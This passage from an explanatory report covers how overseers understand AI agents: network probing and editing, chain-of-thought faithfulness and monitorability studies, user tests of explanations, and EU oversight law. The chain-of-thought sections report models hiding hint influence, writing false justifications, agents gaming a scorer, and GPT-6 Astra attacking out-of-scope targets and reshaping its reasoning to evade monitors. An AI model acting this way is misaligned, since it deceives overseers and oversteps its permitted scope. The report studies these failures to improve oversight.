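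A probe can also mix information the network uses with information it doesn't. Suppose channel 1 drives the action and channel 2 merely copies channel 1. Both predict the action equally well, so a probe may give each a weight of 0.5. An edit with those weights applies only half of the change to channel 1. Taufeeque and colleagues think something like this explains why editing with probes worked less well than editing path channels directly. They conclude that probes find a "predictive, not causal representation". That goes a little far, since their edits with box probes still succeeded 82.5% of the time. Those probes evidently included some channels that affect the agent's moves and others that don't.

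Like blurred pictures, edits can push the network into a state it never reaches in normal play. Bush and colleagues saw signs of this when they scaled their edits by different amounts. Weak edits had too little effect, while very strong ones made the agent less likely to follow the intended route.

The random edits partly address this problem, because they disturb the network by a similar amount. The agent's behavior after the successful edits is more convincing. It solved the puzzle by another route instead of stopping or wandering, and in the corridor puzzles it succeeded where it had previously failed, which damage alone would rarely cause. Researchers could reduce the problem further by copying in activity recorded on a board where the agent takes the long route. Each copied value would then be normal, although the combination might still be unusual.

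An edit that doesn't change the model's behavior can also mislead, because networks often have backups. When Demircan and colleagues disabled a feature in the task with linked points, the model's accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%, but features that matched the error soon reappeared at later stages. If the backup had been complete, accuracy would not have fallen, and the researchers might have concluded that the feature had no function.

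### When several explanations pass the same tests

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence leaves only one candidate. Explanations of a network's mechanism can be unidentifiable even when researchers can measure and edit every number in the network.

Suppose two channels each send a signal of 1 to the output for "right", and the agent goes right whenever the total is at least 1. One researcher claims that channel 1 is the mechanism, deletes everything else and finds that the agent still goes right. Another does the same with channel 2. Both explanations pass this test, but both are incomplete. A stricter test would also require the behaviour to stop when the researcher deletes the named parts. Both explanations fail the stricter test, because the remaining channel is enough to make the agent go right. An explanation that names both channels passes. An explanation that added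 ten irrelevant channels would also pass, so researchers also need to look for the shortest list that passes.

People can also agree on the parts of the network but disagree about what they represent. A high value in a path channel could mean "the agent will push the box right from here" or "pushing right from here is worth a lot". Both descriptions predict that raising the value will make the agent push right, so the edits described above don't show which is correct. Taufeeque and colleagues take the second description seriously because the channels spread favorable and unfavorable information along a route and the direction with the highest value is chosen, much as an agent using Q-values chooses the action with the highest one.

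The two descriptions differ about distance. Each move in Sokoban carries a small penalty, so a true Q-value should be lower at the start of a long route than at the start of a short one. The activity in the path channels doesn't appear to follow this pattern, and the agent's choice of the 13-square route shows that it can choose a longer route over a shorter one. This is evidence against reading the values as ordinary Q-values, but they could still be some other kind of score.

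Rival explanations are easiest to tell apart when they predict different results for some edit, as the rules "shortest route" and "first route to connect" did. Finding that edit may take detailed knowledge of the network, and nobody can try every edit. If two explanations predict the same result for every edit and every board, an overseer can use either to predict or change what the agent does. The difficult cases are explanations whose predictions match on every test so far but would differ on one that nobody has thought to run.

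## Reasons that language-model agents write for themselves

Many current agents are language models that can run programs, browse the web and use other software. Unlike the maze, Atari and Sokoban networks, they can give an overseer an account of a decision in ordinary sentences. Before answering or acting, such a model writes a chain of thought, a passage of working that may run to thousands of words. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason this way.

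An agent's chain of thought may not give the real reason for its decision, but some researchers read it that way. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did. Developers also search chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend this monitoring but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and that later changes to the models could undermine it.

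A chain of thought is faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer, so faithfulness is a claim about the rule as mechanism. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to detect particular things about the model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that the text can be useful evidence for this even if it is unfaithful.

### Adding a hint to the question

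Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask the question again, but add that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the professor. The hint is an intervention on the prompt, much as moving the green square was an intervention on the maze. The result is usually a rate:

acknowledgement rate = switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint / all switches to the hinted answer.

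Language models choose their words partly at random, so some answers would have changed even without the hint. Suppose a model answers C 20% of the time without the hint and 70% of the time with it. Then the hint caused at least (0.70 − 0.20)/0.70, or 71%, of the C answers given with it. The model might have given the others anyway, so its reasoning could mention the professor in only 71% of these cases and still omit nothing.

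### What the hint tests found

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* added six types of hint to questions from two standard knowledge tests. As Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so longer explanations are not necessarily more open.

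The Anthropic researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, according to Young. The models also often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers, according to a Brazilian press report, Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

Young ran a similar test on 12 models, again including DeepSeek-R1, with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The five hints that added text caused models to switch answers 10,276 times. A language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint rather than just mentioned it. By this standard, the acknowledgement rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A second method used a keyword search, and three other judges reviewed the cases without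 a match.

| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, key words and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data label this answer correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

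The two methods' results differ most for the hint that gives a professor's opinion. A chain of thought that mentions the professor, dismisses the opinion and then argues for the same answer would pass the keyword search but might not pass the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with the single judge, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard of acknowledgement explain the difference. An acknowledgement rate therefore depends on the hint and the judge as well as the model.

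Chance may have lowered some of these rates, because Young asked each question only once with each hint. In a sixth condition, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, 186 answers switched to it. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row of the table were also due to chance, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in none of them, the rate for the remaining switches would be about 50%.

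What the overseer learns also depends on which text they read. In a rougher keyword comparison, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young interprets this as the models suppressing the acknowledgement. A simpler possible explanation is that the models were instructed to select one option, so they had little reason to explain their choice.

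### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can omit a hint and still describe part of the real process. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models. In at least 80% of switches, the reasoning didn't mention the hint. They then applied two other tests to these cases.

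One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had been contributing to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one combination of model and hint. The other test altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time, then checked whether its answer changed. For one model, at least half of the chains that the researchers could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

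Zaman and Srivastava also used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a hint's influence passes through the written reasoning. In its standard form, it calculates

indirect effect = P(C | no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − P(C | no hint, reasoning written without it).

Researchers found that reasoning can carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. A professor's opinion that the answer is C may lead the model to write an argument for C, which may then lead it to answer C. In a hypothetical case, replacing the reasoning alone raises the probability of answering C from 0.05 to 0.65.

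This is a good objection to calling every omission unfaithful, but it doesn't help an overseer much. Although the argument for C would be a real cause of the answer, the overseer wouldn't know that if the professor had favoured D, the result might have been an equally convincing argument for D.

Their last test asked whether the hint appears in at least one of several chains of thought for the same question. With the professor hint, the probability for one model rose to nearly 0.9 with 16 chains. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the model had left the hint out for lack of space. But if each chain has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability that at least one of 16 does so is

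1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89.

An overseer investigating an action usually has only the one chain of thought that preceded it. For two other hint types, sampling more chains made little difference, which suggests that lack of space wasn't the main problem there.

### Tasks that need written working

The case for reading chains of thought is strongest when the model can't do the task without them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that the text may contain enough information to monitor models in practice. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses for planning and for remembering intermediate results. A model doesn't need a scratchpad to use a hint that gives the answer to a multiple-choice question, since it can copy the letter. But if a harmful plan takes 20 steps and the model can't keep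 track of them without writing, it has to write down some of the plan.

An agent may need to write out its reasoning to reach an answer and still leave out the fact an overseer wants. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures of this kind. Its standard is reasonable because the text only has to let a reader identify the key factors behind an answer, not every detail of the computation. For example, an agent comparing suppliers might need to write out long cost calculations but never mention that a line in the prompt made it favour one supplier. An overseer could confirm that every calculation was correct without finding the bias.

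Language models can also do more and more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of tasks that models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year.

### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models. In OpenAI's tests, Astra performed a task, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the records and answered a question about what Astra had done. Some tests added a hint, and others checked whether Sol could identify the steps of a solution or tell that Astra had cheated on a programming task.

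The score is the share of real cases that the reader detects multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A reader with rates of 80% and 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains of thought, more of which were empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when the chains were longer, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent medical rationale, so the reader had trouble detecting the patient's influence.

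Astra's final answers in that test cited the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, which is an improvement for anyone who reads the answers. But when the reader saw all the reasoning, actions and answers, Astra generally scored lower than its predecessor.

OpenAI also measured controllability, how well a model can follow instructions to change its chain of thought. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. High controllability makes the absence of suspicious reasoning less reassuring, though it doesn't show that a model is hiding anything.

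OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended on reading the chain of thought, less informative reasoning could explain part of the difference.

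More text does not always help the reader. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it read only the record of actions and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought, according to Exame. OpenAI published neither the number of cases nor an explanation. In OpenAI's September tests, by contrast, readers that saw the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. A plausible justification may sometimes lead a reader to drop a correct suspicion, but the AISI comparison doesn't establish that this happened here.

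### How training changes the link

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use a shortcut without teaching it to mention the shortcut. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) shows this with arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer. The suggestion was right 75% of the time during training, so a model could score about 75% by copying it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong suggestions, while its reasoning seldom mentioned them. Each of four changes to the training made the model mention the suggestions substantially more often.

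Astra's developers are fairly confident that their grading put no significant direct pressure on its chain of thought, yet its controllability rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase controllability, and that better base models can do more without written reasoning. The researchers call these two measures imperfect proxies, but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

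Further training may partly reverse the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its own output. They measure this by mutual information,

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning),

where H is uncertainty in bits. If an agent is equally likely to approve or reject a request, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If reading the reasoning always lets someone predict the decision with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplies 0.53. The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative.

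However, the reward depends on how well the chain of thought predicts the decision, not on whether it gives the right cause. A chain of thought consisting only of "I will reject this" would let a reader predict the decision perfectly without explaining it. Such a prediction may be enough for an overseer who wants to stop a harmful action in time, but not for one who wants to correct whatever led to it.

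### Testing a reason the agent has given

If a maze agent writes "I am going right because the green square is there", an overseer can predict its next move well and has a hypothesis about the cause. But a network that had memorised a place in the maze, rather than learned to follow the square, could produce the same sentence. Moving the square would test the hypothesis, and replacing the sentence while leaving the maze unchanged would show whether the written words affect the move.

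Investigators often have to infer a motive from records. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research that found sustained efforts to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats.

In AISI's tests of Astra, described in OpenAI's system card, the model sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope of simulated cybersecurity exercises. In a subset of runs chosen because such attacks were more likely there, Astra discussed the scope in its chain of thought every time, but often attacked out-of-scope targets anyway. The discussion showed that Astra's reasoning included the limits, but not that the limits controlled its actions. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the behaviour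 fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. This experiment added evidence that the wording of the instructions had a large effect on what Astra did.

Astra also frequently wrote that the environment might be simulated. An overseer might take this as the reason for the attacks and conclude that the agent would behave well in a real network. OpenAI reports that AISI doesn't yet know how far the suspicion influenced Astra's actions and is running further experiments. Researchers could correct the inaccuracies that Astra noticed, keep the task the same and see whether the attacks become less common. If Astra stopped writing about a simulation but attacked just as often, the suspicion probably hadn't caused the attacks. Even then, the suspicion might have only stopped appearing in the text. To check, researchers might have to look inside the model, as Demircan and colleagues did when they disabled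 value-tracking features in a language model.

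## What people understand after seeing an explanation

Experiments on a network can show that an explanation of it is correct, but an overseer may still misread the explanation. Researchers rarely check for this. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning.

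Existing studies mostly measure one of four outcomes: whether people can predict the agent's next action, choose the better of two agents, spot a flawed agent, or feel confident that they understand. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. With the place-memorising network in the small maze, for example, an overseer can predict every familiar move and feel sure of the explanation but still miss the flaw. Someone could also pick the better of two Pac-Man agents by noticing which one dies less often, without being able to predict either agent's moves.

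### Predicting the next move

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment in which 40 people tried to predict an agent's moves in Ms. Pac-Man. Each of ten video clips stopped just before an important move. Half the participants then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip. The other half saw object saliency maps of the same moments, which shade each object by how much it affects the agent's Q-value. The group with maps predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the group with screenshots 56.5%, not a significant difference.

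Iyer and colleagues conclude that the maps and screenshots were equally helpful. However, no group saw only the clip, so it's possible that neither helped. The groups were also small, and if the reported spreads are standard deviations, the results are compatible with the maps lowering accuracy by about 6 percentage points or raising it by about 9, compared with the screenshots.

Results differed widely between clips, which the averages don't show. In one clip, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to go left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down towards some pellets. In another, the screenshot group did better. The maps may be most useful when the agent's priorities differ from a human player's, but an overseer can't tell in advance when they will differ.

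A newer study, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), tested explanations of how a team of agents divides up its tasks. Participants saw a map on which the team had failed a task, with an explanation of which conditions the team hadn't met. They then used the explanation to predict what would happen on a second map. Their answers were more accurate than with baseline explanations, which left out how the agents depended on one another. This is a good test because people had to apply the explanation to a new case. But the comparison was between two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show how well people would have done with none.

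### Choosing the better agent from selected moments

Nobody can watch every game an agent plays, so a summary has to select moments. HIGHLIGHTS, which picks them by their Q-values, originally defined the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

the difference between the best and worst actions. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, replaced the worst action with the second best, which makes importance equal to the action gap. If three actions are worth 12, 11.8 and 3, the importance falls from 9 to 0.2. They made this change because their Ms. Pac-Man agents had nine actions and had hardly tried some of them, so the lowest Q-value could be meaningless.

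The new definition has its own weakness, because some of the nine actions, such as "left" and "up-left", often do the same thing. If both lead to safety and every other action leads to a ghost, the action gap is close to zero, so the method would treat a life-or-death moment as unimportant.

Huber and colleagues trained one agent on the ordinary score, one only to eat power pills, and one on the ordinary score with a penalty for being caught by a ghost. They showed 133 people video summaries of five moments per agent, with ten steps before and after each. Some participants saw moments chosen by action gap, with near-duplicates skipped, while others saw random moments. Half the summaries of each kind had saliency maps laid over them. Participants chose which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf. They also named the objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining a point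 for a correct object and usually losing one for a wrong object.

| Moments shown | Better agent chosen | Score for naming objects | Satisfaction when naming objects (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 1.50 | 3.17 |
| Random, with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 | 3.12 |
| Chosen by action gap | 70% | 2.50 | 3.63 |
| Chosen by action gap, with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 | 3.52 |

People who saw only random moments picked the better agent about as often as they would have by guessing (50%). Choosing moments by action gap improved scores on both tasks, but the improvement in picking an agent was statistically significant only without saliency maps. Adding the maps to the action-gap summaries barely changed either score. It may have improved people's written descriptions of the agents' strategies, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.088).

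When the moments were chosen at random, the maps seem to have had opposite effects on the two tasks. People chose the better agent somewhat more often (p = 0.062), but their score for naming objects fell by half. Huber and colleagues tested only whether the maps improved the scores, which gave a p-value of 0.965 for naming objects. A test for harm would have given roughly 0.04. This result was picked from several after the fact and needs replication, but it suggests that people can get better at choosing between agents while getting worse at identifying what drives those agents.

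### Spotting a planted flaw

When two agents play equally well, comparing their performance can't reveal that one is flawed. Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students about two such agents from their Breakout experiments, only one of which relied on the planted hint pixels. The students watched videos of both agents and answered questions, then watched the same videos with saliency maps.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | After plain video | After saliency maps |
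|---|---|---|
| The sound agent | 11 students | 18 students |
| The agent that relied on hints | 15 students | 8 students |
| Can't tell | 5 students | 5 students |

The maps probably helped, but some of the improvement could have come from watching the videos a second time. A separate group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how much.

After seeing the maps, 21 students recognised that the flawed agent mainly used the hints. Only 18 chose the sound agent as more robust, so at least three recognised the reliance on hints but did not choose the sound agent. The task was easier than real oversight in one respect, because the question prompted students to look for a difference between two agents. An overseer usually has only one agent and may have no reason to suspect it.

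### Working out what an agent is trying to do

An overseer may also want to know whether an agent is pursuing the goal that its designers intended. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2023), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, try to show this with "strategic states", which serve as intermediate goals. Their method first groups states that the agent's most likely routes connect. For each state s in a group Φ, it then calculates

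C(s, Φ) = the number of most likely paths out of Φ that pass through s.

The method counts how many paths out of a group of states pass through each state. It selects states with high counts, but avoids choosing several that are close together on the agent's routes. In a grid of four rooms, the groups roughly match the rooms and the selected states, called strategic states, are the doorways. Suppose a room has 20 squares and there are 60 squares outside it. Counting one path from each square inside to each square outside gives 1,200 paths. If 900 of them go through one door, that door has a count of 900. HIGHLIGHTS would select the doorway only if a wrong action there would greatly reduce the agent's expected reward.

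In their user study, Luss and colleagues trained one agent to eat food in a small version of Pac-Man and another to hunt the ghost. Each participant answered ten questions with strategic states and ten with a VIPER decision tree, which the researchers had turned into pictures. Participants could answer "eat", "hunt" or "unclear". In the 32 responses the researchers analysed, people were significantly more accurate with strategic states (p = 0.01) and answered "unclear" less than 5% of the time, compared with more than 25% with the tree.

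Those answers may explain much of the difference in accuracy. If "unclear" counted as wrong, the tree could have scored at most 75%. But recognising that an explanation is unclear is much safer for an overseer than misunderstanding it. The participants also knew the two possible aims in advance, which made the task easier than working out an unknown aim.

Towers and colleagues set a harder test, asking 100 people to identify an agent's goal from four kinds of explanation. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. The explanations were a video of the agent's decisions from a similar moment in its training, a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, a sentence stating its next action, and a saliency map. The table counts "confident" and "very confident" answers together.

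| Explanation | Correct goal | Confident answers | Confident answers that were correct | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar training experience | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People had to identify which of four goals an agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. A sentence stating the agent's next action would let an overseer predict that action perfectly, but it barely helped people identify the goal. The forecast helped more, mainly because of the agent that was trying to lose a life. Only that agent's forecast showed negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. Their accuracy for the other three goals was close to chance.

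Of these explanations, the training videos are the most like snapshots. They provide some indirect evidence about whether people can use weighted snapshots, which Dao and colleagues didn't test in their experiments with the maze, Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. The result is encouraging for the general idea of showing people similar training experiences. However, a video shows what the agent did next, which a still picture with a weight doesn't. Towers and colleagues also had no group that watched ordinary gameplay, so people may have benefited simply from seeing the agent move.

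Even with the videos, people made mistakes that matter for debugging. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, more people thought it was pursuing energy pills and ghosts than identified the goal correctly. Dao and colleagues concluded from three still pictures that their agent overvalued food, and still pictures seem to leave at least as much room for this kind of mistake as videos do.

### How much confidence is worth

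People in the same study rated their understanding almost as highly with the next-action sentence as with the video, although they identified the goal only about half as often. Ten of the 48 "very confident" answers they gave with the sentence were correct. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones, although four of the five "very unconfident" answers were also right. Before relying on their own confidence, an overseer would therefore need to know how well confidence tracks accuracy for the kind of explanation they are using.

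Satisfaction ratings can also fail to reflect a real improvement. In Huber and colleagues' agent-choosing task, people who saw moments selected by action gap did significantly better than those who saw random moments, but were not significantly more satisfied.

In pilot tests for the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) noticed that people often rated a test question as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. This may be one reason why ratings mislead. An overseer who wrongly believes an agent is safe may value an explanation that doesn't correct that belief.

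### Teaching with mistakes

Narayan tried to correct such beliefs directly. Pupils sometimes remember mathematics longer when they find and fix a wrong answer, and Narayan used this method to teach people about two simulated robots, a taxi that delivers packages and a robot that can save energy by picking up a skateboard. The taxi loses points for each move and for driving through mud. Many people in earlier studies had sent it through the mud because they underestimated the penalty. Participants in one group saw mistakes like this, explained what was wrong and drew the correct route. A second group predicted routes and explained their reasoning, while a control group only predicted routes.

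The main measures were how often people gave the best route and their regret,

regret = reward of the best route − reward of the participant's route.

Thirty-nine people took a test straight after the lesson, and 30 of them took another one to two days later. Between the two tests, the control group got slightly worse and the other groups improved, but the differences between groups were not significant for either the number of best routes (p = 0.59) or regret (p = 0.23). The data supported none of the six hypotheses, although the abstract presents the pattern as a sign that erroneous examples and self-explanation help people remember a robot's policy. The second test had only 8 to 12 people per group, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40.

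Participants who explained their answers in terms of rewards and costs generally predicted the robots better than those who relied on copying earlier examples or restating the task. Lage and colleagues saw the same pattern with their coloured grid. The same caution applies here, since participants chose their own approach and only two mainly copied.

### Reading rules written in logic

A written rule might seem to leave less to interpretation than a video. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what a system must do and when. For example,

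F₍₀,₁₀₎(at flag) ∧ F₍₁₀,₂₀₎(at home)

means that the agent must reach the flag at some point in the first ten steps and be home at some point in the next ten. F stands for "eventually", and another operator, G, stands for "always".

Sixty-two people read rules like this for a blue team playing capture the flag and decided whether every plan that followed the rules would win. The example above would fail if a red agent were nearby, because nothing in it stops blue from running into red on the way. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants imagined one successful route and stopped there, which makes this kind of failure easy to miss.

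On average, people judged 45% of the rules correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers. They tended to approve rules whether or not they were valid, so they were usually right about valid rules. They were usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose, which are the most important ones for an overseer to catch.

Siu and colleagues presented the rules as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. People preferred the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and check systems, were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers. Across all participants, those more familiar with these methods tended to score better, though the correlation was modest (0.28).

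The participants were new to the game, so longer practice might improve these results. But the difficulty also affects proofs like the one Bastani and colleagues produced for their Pong tree. A computer can check that the tree satisfies a rule, but a person has to judge whether the rule covers everything they want to prevent. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example plans alongside the rules. Plans that obey the rules and still lose would probably be the most useful examples.

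### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate for the system, overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

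An overseer can stop a system without an explanation if the stop control works and they know when to use it. The other abilities needed for oversight are harder to secure. In Greydanus and colleagues' survey, 13 of the 31 students failed to pick the sound agent, even with a saliency map and a question that prompted them to compare the two agents. Most of the confident answers that Towers and colleagues collected were wrong. Siu and colleagues' participants showed a bias towards approval, which a rule about automation bias is meant to counter.

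Most of these people were volunteers with a few minutes' training on a game, so trained staff who know their system may do much better. A developer could test this by giving staff a mixture of sound agents and agents with planted faults, then counting the faults they miss and the sound agents they stop. Asking staff whether they find an explanation clear can't establish that they do better.
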